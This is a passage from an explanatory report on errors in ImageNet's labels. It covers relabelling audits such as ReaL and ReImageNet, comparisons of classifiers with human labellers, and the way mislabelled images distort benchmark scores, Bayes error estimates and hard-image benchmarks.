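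Wrong labels may also contribute. In 2026 Volkov and colleagues took the images on which two very different models, GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP 2, gave the same answer. That answer conflicted with the new ReImageNet labels for 4.7% of these images in ImageNet, and with the reference labels for 11.2% of them in ImageNetV2. The models agreed on 6,801 of the 10,000 ImageNetV2 images, so the difference comes to about 436 wrong labels, which Volkov and colleagues treat as a minimum.

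That calculation assumes that the two models are as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet, which is in dispute. It also compares ImageNet images that can have several valid labels with ImageNetV2 images that have only one. For some of the 436, the label and the models' answers may both be correct, but for different objects. Wrong labels would have had little effect on the 2020 human test anyway, because the five people had reviewed the answers for each image.

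### The 2022 review of the remaining mistakes

By 2022 the best models had top-1 accuracies of around 90%, and it was unclear how many of their remaining errors were real. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues reviewed those errors by hand in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022). Most of the team worked at Google, and one member, Rebecca Roelofs, had worked on the 2020 test.

The first model reviewed was ViT-3B, a supervised classifier with about three billion parameters. On the 20,000 ImageNet images with 2020 labels, it had a multi-label accuracy of 96.3% and made 676 apparent mistakes, all of which a panel of five examined. In 221 cases, no earlier model had given the same answer, so nobody had judged it. The panel decided that in 140 of these the model was right or the original label was wrong. It then re-examined the remaining 536 apparent mistakes and cleared another 158, some of them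 because the 2020 reviewers had missed an object.

Of the 676 mistakes, 298 (44%) turned out to be valid answers, unclear cases or labelling errors. The paper's title comes from a picture of unbaked dough that the model called a bagel. In another case the model called a plain yellow car a taxi. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, identified the city, searched for pictures of its taxis and found the same car. With the corrected labels, ViT-3B scored 97.9%.

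A second model, Greedy Soups, which averages the weights of several trained networks, gave 198 more answers that nobody had reviewed. The panel judged 92 of them correct, and the model's final score was 98.6%.

The panel then graded the remaining errors. It called an error "major" if a person who understood the classes would find it obviously wrong, as when ViT-3B labelled pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. About 41% of ViT-3B's 378 errors were major, as were 36% of Greedy Soups' 249 errors. For ViT-3B, this is about 155 of 20,000 images, or less than 1%. In most of the other errors, the models confused similar classes, such as two breeds of large white dog.

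From the major errors, the team built a small test called ImageNet-M, with 68 images on which at least three of four strong models had failed badly. The best of the newer models they tested got 42 right. Because the team chose images that were hard for models and clear to people, the score is not a general comparison between the two, but it shows that the errors were not limited to one network.

### Whether the 2022 models beat the best person

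Vasudevan and colleagues also compared the two models with person E on the 1,000 ImageNet images from the 2020 test, using E's original answers and the corrected labels.

| | All classes | Living things | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Person E | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |

Both models were ahead overall, and the paper says that current models outperform the best human on the full set of classes, but the margins are small. On 1,000 images, E made about 26 errors, ViT-3B about 22 and Greedy Soups about 14. The four-image difference between E and ViT-3B is too small to be meaningful. If E and Greedy Soups never failed on the same image, a paired test would put the chance of a gap at least this large between equally accurate labelers at about 8%. Some shared errors would make the evidence that Greedy Soups is better stronger,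 but still modest.

Greedy Soups' whole lead over E comes from plants and animals, where E made about 19 errors and Greedy Soups about 7. On objects, E made about 6 errors and Greedy Soups about 7, so the two were level. Greedy Soups had closed the 2020 gap on ordinary objects, a large improvement in two years, but the table does not show it ahead of people there.

The review also favored the models. The panel looked only at images that a model had got wrong, so its corrections mostly raised the models' scores. It never examined images on which the models repeated a wrong label, so those answers still counted as correct. Nobody re-examined the errors E had left after the 2020 review. If the panel had cleared 44% of them, as it did for ViT-3B, E would have scored about 98.5% and tied with Greedy Soups. The true share would probably be smaller, since the 2020 review had already checked E's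 answers carefully.

On ImageNetV2, where people had been furthest ahead, no one compared the 2022 models with people either. The panel checked 100 of ViT-3B's apparent errors there and found that in 47 the model's answer was valid or the label was faulty, about the same share as on ImageNet. This suggests that the 2020 scores for models on ImageNetV2 may also have been somewhat low. It is unknown how much this would reduce people's lead, because the 2,000 test images had received an extra review and probably had fewer such faults.

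In the 2022 results, the best models matched the best of five trained people on ImageNet's own images and were better at naming species. The results don't establish whether the models were also better at labeling objects, or photographs from outside the original set.

### Scores since 2022

Sorting hundreds of errors by hand is slow, so Peychev, Müller and colleagues wrote a program to do it (*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, 2024) and ran it on 962 models using the corrected 2022 labels. The best models scored above 95% accuracy. As models improved, serious errors fell faster than errors overall, and models trained on more images made fewer serious errors than others with the same accuracy.

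The program left 62 of ViT-3B's 378 errors unexplained, far fewer than the 155 that the human panel had called major, but the two counts measure different things. The program treats an error as explained if, for example, the predicted label is an object that often appears alongside the one in the picture. If a model labels a picture of a desk and a mouse "desktop computer" when there is no computer in it, the program counts the error as explained, but a person would still call it plainly wrong.

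Scores from 2025 and 2026 on these labels are hard to find, and researchers seem to have moved to other sets of labels. The best classifier that Volkov and colleagues tested on ReImageNet scored 91.4%. This is not comparable with the 98.6% from 2022, because ReImageNet's annotators labelled the images from scratch, using revised class definitions. Person E has no score on the ReImageNet labels.

In 2026, models still scored lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, at least by top-1 accuracy. *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) includes scores for six well-known medium-sized networks, each kept fixed while a final layer was trained on ImageNet's labels. The strongest, a version of Meta's DINOv3, scored 83.6% on ImageNet and 74.9% on ImageNetV2, and the six lost between 8.6 and 9.9 points. These are not the year's largest models, and the scores are not multi-label, so they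 don't show how the best current models would compare with the five people tested in 2020.

Only a new test with people could settle that, and there appears to be no published repeat of the 2020 one. The closest is a smaller exercise from March 2026, in which Kisel and colleagues went back to images where GPT-4o's answers had differed from those of their own trained annotators. The annotators saw each image again, with the competing answers listed anonymously. On images with a single label, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own in about half of the cases. So careful annotators miss things that a model identifies, but the model was wrong in the other half. The exercise gives no accuracy score for the annotators, and it covers only images on which their answers and GPT-4o's already differed.

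## What relabelling ImageNet found

Comparing models with the people who labelled ImageNet requires new labels. Shankar and colleagues made some for their human test in 2020, and four other teams have relabelled all or part of the validation set, most recently in August 2026. Their estimates of the share of wrong labels range from about 3% to 20%, mostly because the teams counted different things as wrong. Under a common definition, the more thorough estimates are between about 9% and 16%.

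### Networks suggest labels and crowd workers judge them

Three of the teams had neural networks suggest labels and paid crowd workers to judge the suggestions.

For *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer's team made a set of labels called ReaL (Reassessed Labels). From an initial 19 models, the team picked six whose combined suggestions included 97% of the labels that five computer vision experts had accepted when labelling 256 images by hand. These suggestions averaged 7.4 per image and always included the original label, but only 28% were correct. When all six models agreed with the original label, the team kept it without review, so people looked at only 24,889 of the 50,000 images. Five crowd workers judged each of these, answering yes or no to a suggested label if they were 95% sure and "maybe" otherwise. The team used a statistical method to estimate how often each worker erred and weight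 the votes accordingly. Few workers could tell similar animals apart, so the original label counted as a sixth vote on animal images.

Tsipras and colleagues took ten images from each class. They combined the original label with the five best guesses from each of ten models, which gave about 14 labels per image. For each label, nine crowd workers then answered ImageNet's original question of whether the image contains an object of that class. Another nine workers saw the labels with the most support side by side and chose one for each object and one for the main object.

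When workers judged labels one at a time, as ImageNet's workers had, they accepted another label at least as often as the original on nearly 40% of the images. They often accepted as many as ten classes for an image even when they saw only one object in it. They chose far fewer when they could compare the labels. This supports the suspicion that ImageNet's workers accepted many of the search engines' mistakes.

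Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to search for likely errors before they showed any images to people. Their method, confident learning, starts from a network's estimate of how probable each class is for each image. From these probabilities it estimates how often an image with the given label $\tilde y$ has the true label $y^*$. The estimated share of wrong labels is what remains after adding up the cases where the two coincide:

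$$\rho = 1 - \sum_i \hat p(\tilde y = i,\ y^* = i).$$

For a set of $n$ images, the program then flags the $\rho n$ images where the network's probability for another class exceeds its probability for the given label by the most. Using probabilities from a ResNet-50, it flagged 5,440 ImageNet images. Five crowd workers judged whether each one showed the originally labelled class, the class the network suggested, both or neither.

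### ReImageNet and its seven annotators

Volkov and colleagues at the Czech Technical University in Prague recruited and trained seven annotators instead of using crowd workers. The annotators were 16 to 50 years old, and their education ranged from high school to university. They included geology specialists and dog and car enthusiasts, but the team does not count them as domain experts.

The team divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, so that an annotator had to keep only a few in mind at a time. Half the groups had seven classes or fewer, and the largest, birds, had 59. Before labelling a group, the annotator looked through the images filed under each class and wrote a definition of the class based on those images.

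The relabelling team needed definitions because many class names do not match the pictures. The class "ear, spike, capitulum" is supposed to mean the grain-bearing spike of a cereal plant, but most of its images show corn. "Tiger cat" contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) had already catalogued such overlapping and ambiguous definitions. The relabelling team preferred to rename a class rather than discard its images.

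Annotators then drew a box around each object that stood out and gave it one or more labels. They could see five boxes from an object-detection program and the 20 classes that an image-text model ranked most likely, with example pictures of each. For animals they consulted iNaturalist, a website with wildlife photographs identified by experts. If they could not decide, they marked an object "not sure", and if nothing in the image was on the list, they recorded that. The team occasionally gave the same images to several annotators, without telling them, to see whether they agreed.

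Some labels required research beyond looking at the image. One photograph was labelled Saharan horned viper, a snake that looks almost identical to the American sidewinder. The team ran a reverse image search, traced the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and changed the label to sidewinder.

The annotators kept finding cases that the definitions did not cover, so the definitions changed during the work. Volkov and colleagues therefore began a second pass, in which annotators check earlier work against the final definitions. The annotators now see suggestions from multimodal language models, because GPT-4o had often corrected annotators in an earlier trial. The second pass was still under way in August 2026, and the team expected it to make only minor changes.

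### How many original labels are wrong

The lowest estimate of wrong labels, 2.7%, comes from Tsipras and colleagues. For 150 of their 10,000 images, no worker said that the image contained the labelled object. For another 119, no worker chose the label when they saw the candidates side by side. The true share must be higher, because this estimate leaves out wrong labels that even one worker chose by mistake.

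Northcutt and colleagues confirmed 2,916 errors among their 5,440 flagged images, which is nearly 6% of the validation set. They counted a label as an error unless at least three of five workers chose it alone. Their count breaks down as follows:

| What most workers chose | Images |
|---|---|
| The network's suggestion | 1,428 |
| Both labels | 597 |
| Neither label | 293 |
| No majority | 598 |

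In the 597 images with both labels, the original label names something that is in the image. If a label is wrong only when it names something not in the image, these images no longer count, and the share of wrong labels falls to between 3.4% and 4.6%, depending on how many of the images without a majority have wrong labels.

This is a minimum, because the program could have missed errors. To check, Northcutt and colleagues had more careful reviewers look at one unflagged image from each of the 1,000 classes, and at one flagged image from each of the 934 classes that had any. Northcutt and colleagues call these reviewers experts, although the reviewers were not subject specialists and looked up unfamiliar classes online. The reviewers averaged 67 seconds per label, compared with five for the crowd workers. They found a problem with 16% of the unflagged images, and Northcutt and colleagues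 concluded that the error rate for the whole set is closer to 20%.

Other researchers have quoted the 20% figure, including Kisel and colleagues in March 2026, but it also includes images on which two labels are valid. Without them, the reviewers found wrong labels on 6.9% of the unflagged images and 28.3% of the flagged ones. Weighting these by the size of the two groups gives

$$0.891 \times 6.9\% + 0.109 \times 28.3\% \approx 9.2\%.$$

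So about half of the 20% consists of labels that are correct but incomplete.

ReImageNet's figure of about 12% also combines two groups of images. Of the 50,000 images, 4,150 (8.3%) show something on ImageNet's list, but not what the original label names. Another 1,886 (3.8%) show nothing on the list. The annotators found several valid labels for 33.3% of the images, and the original label was usually one of them.

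The 3.8% is less certain than the 8.3%. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) re-checked images to which ReImageNet's annotators had assigned no class and built a benchmark from the 2,597 it verified. The annotators had marked only 474 of these as showing no ImageNet class and the other 2,123 as uncertain. The total is also higher than 1,886, probably because the two projects used different versions of the labels or treated uncertain images differently. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), a study of benchmarks made of difficult images, excluded the 2% of images with an uncertain annotation and found a label error rate of 11.1%.

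ReaL gives the highest rate under this definition. The original label is among the accepted ones for 90.02% of the 46,837 images that kept any label, so about 4,674 original labels are wrong. Adding the 3,163 images for which the raters accepted no label brings the total to 7,837, or 15.7% of the validation set.

None of these judges were species specialists, who are needed to find the flaws in ImageNet's hundreds of animal classes. Ecologists audited 13,450 validation images in 269 classes, mostly of wild animals, and found 12% of the labels wrong, with more than 90% wrong in some classes, according to *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024). Annotators working from websites probably missed some of these errors, so the true error rate for the whole set could be somewhat above ReImageNet's estimate.

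### Scoring the original labels like a competitor

In 2020, Beyer's team scored ImageNet's original labels against the new ReaL labels, as if the original labels were another model's predictions. The original labels scored 90.02%, lower than two supervised classifiers, NoisyStudent-L2 (90.55%) and BiT-L (90.54%), and a combination of the three best models (91.20%). The team concluded that the original labels were no longer the best predictor of which labels people accept.

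The single models' lead over the original labels is small, at about 250 images, but it is unlikely to be luck. Even in the case least favourable to the model, where NoisyStudent-L2 and the original labels never failed on the same image, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1% of the time.

The answer key might still have favoured the models, because raters could only accept labels that a model had suggested or that ImageNet had already assigned. BiT-L was one of the six models that suggested labels, but NoisyStudent-L2 did just as well without being one of them. The original labels also had advantages, such as the extra vote on animals and automatic approval whenever the six models agreed with them.

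Tsipras and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by showing crowd workers the answers of models of different quality and counting how often the workers accepted them. Workers accepted the best models' answers, and named them as the main object, almost as often as the original labels. The team concluded that non-experts could hardly tell these answers from the original labels.

That result is weaker than it sounds. The best model in the study, EfficientNet-B7, gave the original label on about 85% of the images, so on those there were no two answers to compare. The other 15% are more informative. Workers also accepted many of the model's answers on these images, and the better models made fewer mistakes that nobody would accept. But a worker who cannot distinguish two terriers will accept either name, so the test could not show which was right.

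The same study gives clearer evidence that agreement with ImageNet's labels is a poor measure of the ability to recognize objects. When the workers chose the main object in each image from a short list that included the original label, their choice matched that label only about 80% of the time. EfficientNet-B7 matched it more often while choosing from 1,000 classes, but unlike the workers, it had trained on ImageNet's labels.

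### The 2026 scores

The ReImageNet scores of EVA-02 and nine other models cover the 48,114 images that show at least one listed class. Volkov and colleagues do not give a score for the original labels, but a reader can calculate one from their counts. The original label is right on 28,685 images with one valid label and on 15,279 with several, which makes 43,964:

$$\frac{28{,}685 + 15{,}279}{48{,}114} = 91.4\%.$$

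This is also EVA-02's score. The next table splits the images by whether the original label was right. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies that Volkov and colleagues report for smaller groups of images.

| Answers from | All 48,114 images | Original label right (43,964) | Original label wrong (4,150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 91.4% | 100% | 0% |
| EVA-02 (supervised classifier) | 91.4% | 96.8% | 33.6% |
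| SigLIP 2, largest version (image-text model) | 89.0% | 93.6% | 40.1% |
| GPT-5.4 (multimodal language model) | 77.6% | 80.8% | 44.1% |

EVA-02 was right on about 1,396 images where the original label was wrong, and wrong on about 1,394 where the label was right. With that many disagreements, chance could produce a gap of up to roughly 0.2 percentage points in either direction, so the two are equally accurate to within that margin.

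The tie is between a machine and the whole procedure that produced ImageNet's original labels. Those labels came from search queries and crowd workers' votes, and ImageNet's builders made them more accurate by dropping images with unconvincing votes. The tie doesn't show how the machine compares with trained annotators, such as the five people in the 2020 test. ReImageNet's own seven annotators have no score because their labels serve as the answer key.

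EVA-02 trained on labels made in the same way as the original ones, so it is not independent of them either. Among images whose original label was wrong, it was right on only 36% of those with one valid label and 30% of those with several.

EVA-02 often gave the label that the annotators had rejected. The published scores give a rough minimum for how often this happened. EVA-02 matched the original label on about 43,943 images in this group but gave only 42,571 correct answers. It therefore repeated a wrong label on at least about 1,372 images, which is at least a third of the group's wrong labels.

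Some of these could be mistakes that any labeller might make, such as confusing one snake with another. But Beyer's team found that models also learn labelling patterns that have little to do with what an image shows. Images of desktop computers nearly always include a monitor, a keyboard or a desk, which are also ImageNet classes. A labeller who recognised everything and picked one valid label at random would match the original label on about 30% of the images in the "desktop computer" class. Two of the strongest models of 2020 matched it on 71%.

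SigLIP 2 and GPT-5.4 did better than EVA-02 on the wrongly labelled images and worse on the rest, as one would expect of models that depend less on ImageNet's labels. GPT-5.4's total was low partly because it was tested without the class list. Kisel and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an older model, scored about five points lower without the list.

### Why the audits disagree

ReaL and ReImageNet cover the same images, so Guo could compare them directly. The two agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of the 48,912 images with a definite ReImageNet annotation. Much of this agreement is expected because most labels are right. Two audits that rejected labels independently, at the same rates as these two, would agree on about 77% of the images.

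| | ReImageNet: label right | ReImageNet: label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **ReaL: label right** | 39,054 | 2,402 |
| **ReaL: label wrong** | 4,448 | 3,008 |

Of the 9,858 labels that at least one audit rejected, only 31% were rejected by both. So the overall error rate is much better established than whether any particular doubtful label is wrong.

Guo attributes ReaL's higher rate mainly to the 6% of images for which its raters accepted none of the suggested labels. The raters had to be 95% sure to accept a label, and they could not add one that had not been suggested. ReImageNet's annotators had studied the classes, could look things up, and could label any listed object they noticed.

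In Guo's study, two multimodal language models from 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, judged the original labels of 292 random validation images with a definite annotation. ReImageNet's annotators had also rejected 68% of the labels that both models rejected, but only 36% of the labels that ReaL's raters rejected in the same sample. This suggests that ReImageNet is more reliable than ReaL, though the models jointly rejected only about 22 labels, and ReImageNet's annotators had seen suggestions from a model.

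Definitions are another source of disagreement. ReImageNet's annotators wrote definitions to fit the images, while the earlier teams kept ImageNet's classes unchanged. Whether corn belongs under "ear, spike, capitulum" depends on which definition the judge uses. Results also depend on how many objects people list in each image. ReaL has several valid labels for 14.9% of its images, Tsipras and colleagues found several in 21.6%, and ReImageNet's annotators, who began by marking everything they could find, found several in 33.3%. Each label added to an image makes it more likely that the original label and the model's prediction will count as correct.

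These choices are large enough to change who wins. Volkov and colleagues also scored EVA-02 on the earlier answer keys, and their counts again allow a score for the original labels on each:

| Answer key | Images with a valid label | Original labels | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReaL | 46,837 | 90.3% | 91.4% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 9,684 | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 19,549 | 97.7% | 96.3% |
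| ReImageNet | 48,114 | 91.4% | 91.4% |

(The original labels score 90.3% on ReaL here and 90.0% in the 2020 paper, probably because Volkov and colleagues treat pairs such as laptop and notebook computer as the same class.)

EVA-02 is more accurate than the original labels on one answer key, less accurate on another and level on two. Its deficit on the labels of Shankar and colleagues is probably overstated. ViT-3B also scored 96.3% there, and a review of its mistakes raised that to 97.9%, but no one has published a similar review for EVA-02. The safest reading of the four rows is that the best classifiers are now about as accurate as the original labels, give or take a percentage point or so depending on the answer key.

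ReImageNet has biases of its own. Definitions written to fit the existing images make the original labels look better. Suggestions from an image-text model may have nudged annotators towards the answers that such models give, and the second pass could similarly favour the answers of multimodal language models. A mistaken definition affects every image in its class. All seven annotators have a European background and may have missed nuances of the class for the abaya, a robe worn in parts of the Muslim world. Volkov and colleagues describe these biases but have not measured them.

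Some images cannot be labelled with certainty by any procedure. Two photographs in the validation set show white cream on skin. Volkov and colleagues take one to be body paint, because the background looks like a festival, and the other to be sunscreen, because the woman is on a beach in a bikini and sun hat. They concede that either label could be right for either photograph.

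## How wrong labels change the result of a comparison

ReImageNet counted about 12% of ImageNet's original labels as wrong. These errors can change the result of a comparison because they don't affect every labeller's score equally. A labeller who recognises the object loses a point on each wrong label, while one who makes the same mistake as the label gains a point.

### Measured accuracy and true accuracy

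The effect is easiest to calculate for images with one valid label. Suppose the reference label is wrong on a share $e$ of them. Three rates then describe a labeller:

- $a$ is its accuracy on images whose reference label is right.
- $b$ is its accuracy on images whose reference label is wrong.
- $r$ is how often it repeats the wrong reference label on those images.

The benchmark awards a point whenever the answer equals the reference label, so

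$$\text{measured accuracy} = (1-e)\,a + e\,r, \qquad \text{true accuracy} = (1-e)\,a + e\,b.$$

Suppose a fraction $e$ of a benchmark's labels are wrong, and on those images a labeller repeats the wrong label at rate $r$ and gives the correct one at rate $b$. The benchmark then overstates the labeller's accuracy by $e(r-b)$, or understates it if $b$ is greater than $r$.

Here is an invented test in which $e$ is 12%:

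| | $a$ | $b$ | $r$ | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 97% | 97% | 0% | 85.4% | 97.0% |
| Model | 94% | 35% | 50% | 88.7% | 86.9% |

The person is 10.1 points better than the model, but errors in the labels make the model appear 3.4 points better. The person loses 11.6 points for naming objects correctly where the label is wrong, and the model gains 1.8 points for giving the same wrong answer as the label.

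Wrongly labelled images tend to be harder than the others, so assuming that the person does equally well on both favours the person. But the ranking would still reverse if the person labelled only 14% of the wrongly labelled images correctly, as long as the person gave the benchmark's wrong label on fewer than 28%.

If a fraction $e$ of the labels is wrong, the measured gap between two labellers can move by at most $2e$. It moves that far when, on the mislabelled images, one labeller always names the right object and the other always repeats the wrong label. If 12% of the labels are wrong, the limit is 24 percentage points. The claims of February 2015 rested on a gap of 0.16 points. The competition's organisers estimated that 0.3% of the labels were wrong, which could have moved the gap by up to 0.6 points.

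Real values of $b$ and $r$ can be calculated from the scores that Kisel and colleagues published in March 2026 for a partial relabelling of ImageNet. It covered 31,250 images in 625 classes and left out most wild animals. Of these images, 2,972 had a wrong original label but showed another class on the list. The supervised classifier EVA-02 gave a correct answer on 28% of the 2,972 and repeated the wrong label on 61%. GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, gave a correct answer on 38% and repeated the wrong label on 38%. The wrong labels therefore added about three points to EVA-02's score and nothing to GPT-4o's. EVA-02 led by 13.7 points on the original labels and still led by 7.7 on the new ones.

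Of the 18,071 images with one valid label, 10.5% had a wrong original label, so a person who made no mistakes would score 89.5% on the original labels. EVA-02 must have scored at least 92.1% on them, so it would have beaten that person even though its true accuracy on these images was 89.1%.

### How a model can beat the people who trained it

A model's $b$ and $r$ depend largely on what it learned from mistakes in its training labels. A network can become more accurate than the people who labelled its training images if their mistakes are scattered.

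Suppose crowd workers sort 1,000 photographs of cats into ten classes and get 700 right. If the 300 mistakes are spread evenly, each of the nine other classes gets about 33. A network cannot predict which cats the workers will mislabel, so it fits the training labels best by answering "cat" every time. It would then label almost all new photographs of cats correctly, compared with 70% for the workers.

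Now suppose the photographs show Norfolk terriers, and the workers label 600 of the 1,000 as Norwich terriers. "Norwich terrier" is now the answer that best fits the labels, so the network would be wrong on nearly every Norfolk terrier, while the workers were right on 40%. If the workers had mislabeled only 400, the network would have learned the right name. The outcome depends on whether the correct label is still the most common one among images the network treats as similar.

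This condition gives a limit for evenly scattered errors. With $K$ classes and a share $p$ of wrong labels, the correct label keeps a share $1-p$ and each wrong class gets $p/(K-1)$. The correct label is still the most common if

$$1-p > \frac{p}{K-1}, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p < \frac{K-1}{K}.$$

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain deep networks approach the best possible accuracy as the training data grow, even when some of the labels are wrong and the errors get no special treatment. With ten classes, this holds as long as fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong. The proof does not cover errors that favour particular classes.

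In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. If the random labels fell evenly on the ten digits, the right digit made up about 11 of every 101 labels and each wrong digit about 10. The networks still labelled more than 90% of the test digits correctly. The team also reported high accuracy after corrupting the labels of CIFAR and ImageNet, even when the wrong labels favoured easily confused classes. The networks needed more training data as the share of correct labels fell.

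These experiments used artificial errors, and real ones are less random. Northcutt and colleagues had crowd workers check labels in common benchmarks and concluded that most of the errors are systematic, such as mistaking one species for another. To test whether networks reproduce such errors, they took 1,428 ImageNet images for which most workers had rejected the original label in favour of another, and scored 34 networks against both labels.

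| | Gave the wrong original label ($r$) | Gave the corrected label ($b$) |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet (large) | 19.6% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-18 (small) | 6.5% | 82.4% |

NASNet ranked first of the 34 on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks are better at learning the patterns in labelling mistakes, or that researchers have chosen network designs for their high scores on the original labels. The way the images were selected may exaggerate the reversal. A program picked them because a ResNet-50 scored another label above the original, which probably helped ResNet-18, a smaller network of the same family. This selection also explains why $r$ is so much lower here than the 61% for EVA-02.

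Correcting the labels hardly changed the models' ranking on the whole validation set, because the images with corrected labels made up only 2.9% of those that Northcutt and colleagues scored. They calculated that if this share rose to 9%, ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, while ResNet-50 would still lead on the original labels.

ImageNet's training labels contain some errors that average out during training and others that networks learn. Networks trained on these labels could match the new human labels in *Are we done with ImageNet?* slightly better than the original labels did, so some errors must have averaged out. EVA-02 repeats wrong labels, so other errors did not.

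Volkov and colleagues point out that a majority vote among annotators removes random errors but not errors the annotators share. They cite a finding that, for closely similar categories, one expert's label is better than the average of ten crowd workers' labels. Hiring more crowd workers therefore does little to correct ImageNet's terrier labels.

A model also scores higher when the test labels come from the same source as its training labels. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) used a set of ambiguous images to compare networks trained on computer-generated labels with networks trained on human labels. On the images that people disagreed about, the networks trained on computer-generated labels scored about 28% higher against the original computer-generated test labels. When people relabelled the test images, the accuracy of those networks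 fell by 23–32% and the accuracy of the networks trained on human labels rose by about 5–11%, which eliminated or reversed the lead.

### The lowest error that any labeller can reach

Some images do not contain enough information to determine their label, such as the two photographs of white cream on skin, which could be sunscreen or body paint. Even an ideal labeller will sometimes disagree with the reference label on such images. The lowest average error any labeller could reach is called the Bayes error.

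Suppose a blurred picture would be labelled cat 70% of the time and dog 30% of the time. The best answer is cat, and it is wrong 30% of the time. For $N$ images, if $p_{ic}$ is the probability that the reference label of image $i$ is class $c$, the lowest error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(1 - \max_c\, p_{ic}\right).$$

Nobody knows these probabilities, but we can estimate them from the votes of many people. One vote per image doesn't work, because one class then gets a probability of 1 and the estimated error is always zero.

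The main collection of such votes is CIFAR-10H, which covers the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team collected it. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because people would disagree about its pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide. They had 2,571 crowd workers label 200 images each by clicking one of ten class names. An obvious picture appeared every 20 images to catch inattentive workers, and the team discarded 14 workers' answers. That left 511,400 votes, about 51 per image.

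Eight types of network were also more accurate on new images when trained on the share of votes each label received instead of on single labels. Their average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a test set of less similar images.

On average, 95.44% of the votes for an image went to its most popular label, according to *Bayesian Neural Networks with Soft Evidence* (2020). If the reference label for each image is the vote of one randomly chosen person, the lowest possible error is therefore about 4.6%.

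Modern networks have much lower errors than this on CIFAR-10's original labels, which should be impossible if the votes reflect the true probabilities. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) investigated this contradiction in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* by merging the ten classes into two in four ways, for example land animals and vehicles against everything else. Each time, a Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, had a lower error than the votes seemed to allow.

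Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the network had in effect seen the test images. Some CIFAR-10 test images also appear in the training set, but the network's error stayed below the estimated minimum when the team replaced those images, and also on a newly collected test set. The better explanation is that the two sets of labels were based on different information. CIFAR-10's builders labeled each image with the class name they had searched for to find the full-size picture, then shrank the images and asked people to remove mistakes. Peterson's workers saw only the shrunken images and had to choose among ten classes. When Ishida and colleagues instead drew the test labels at random from the workers' votes, the network's error was equal to the estimated minimum or slightly above it.

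They repeated the exercise on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, and collected new votes for it. In a two-class version, an ordinary ResNet-18 had an error of 3.85%, and the estimated minimum was 3.48%.

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, corrected the votes. They ranked the images by the share of workers who had chosen an animal, then adjusted the shares to fit the original labels without changing the order. This works if the order is right, even when the shares are too close to 50%. The corrected estimates of the lowest possible error were far lower than those from the raw votes, and more plausible given that the Vision Transformer made only about five mistakes in 10,000 when separating animals from everything else.

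The team also showed that 50 votes per image are enough for a useful estimate. They lowered the theoretical limit on its error from 56 percentage points to 0.28. The main weakness of CIFAR-10H is therefore what the workers saw, not the number of workers. So far the method works only for two classes.

Guo's 2026 study of benchmark errors provides a rough comparison between people and a model across all ten classes. The most common vote of the roughly 50 workers and the best classifier in the study each differed from the original label on 0.8% of the test images. A single worker differed from the original label on at least 4.6% of images on average, since that label cannot have received more votes than the most popular one.

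The classifier was about as accurate as 50 people together and clearly more accurate than one person. It had an advantage because it learned from labels made the same way as the test labels. The workers were untrained and averaged only about 4.5 seconds per image, so the result covers only quick judgements of tiny pictures. Karpathy, who took more care, had an error of about 6% in his own CIFAR-10 test, so extra care may not help much with images this small.

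### Benchmarks made of images that models get wrong

When models do very well on a benchmark, researchers often build a harder one from the images that models still get wrong. This is meant to collect difficult images, but it also collects mislabeled images that the models identified correctly.

Guo ran 66 supervised classifiers on ImageNet's validation images, and all 66 missed the original label on 1,892 of them. ReImageNet has a definite annotation for 1,833 of those images, and the original label is wrong on 61% of them, compared with 11.1% of all images. According to ReaL, the 2020 relabelling, the share is 69%.

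The increase follows from a simple relation. Let $e$ again be the label error rate of the whole set, $c$ the share of wrongly labelled images that survive the filter, and $f$ the share of all images that survive it. The label error rate among the survivors is then

$$\theta = \frac{e\,c}{f}.$$

Guo's figures give $e = 11.1\%$, $f = 3.75\%$ and $\theta = 61\%$, so $c$, the share of wrongly labelled images that survive, must be about 21%. These images survive if none of the 66 classifiers repeats the mistake in the label. Correctly labelled images survive only if every classifier gets them wrong, which happened to about 1.6% of them.

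The relation also applies to a single labeller, for whom $c$ is $1-r$ and $f$ is the measured error. The invented model above is marked wrong on half of the wrongly labelled images, which accounts for six percentage points of its measured error of 11.3%. More than half of its apparent mistakes are therefore on images with wrong labels.

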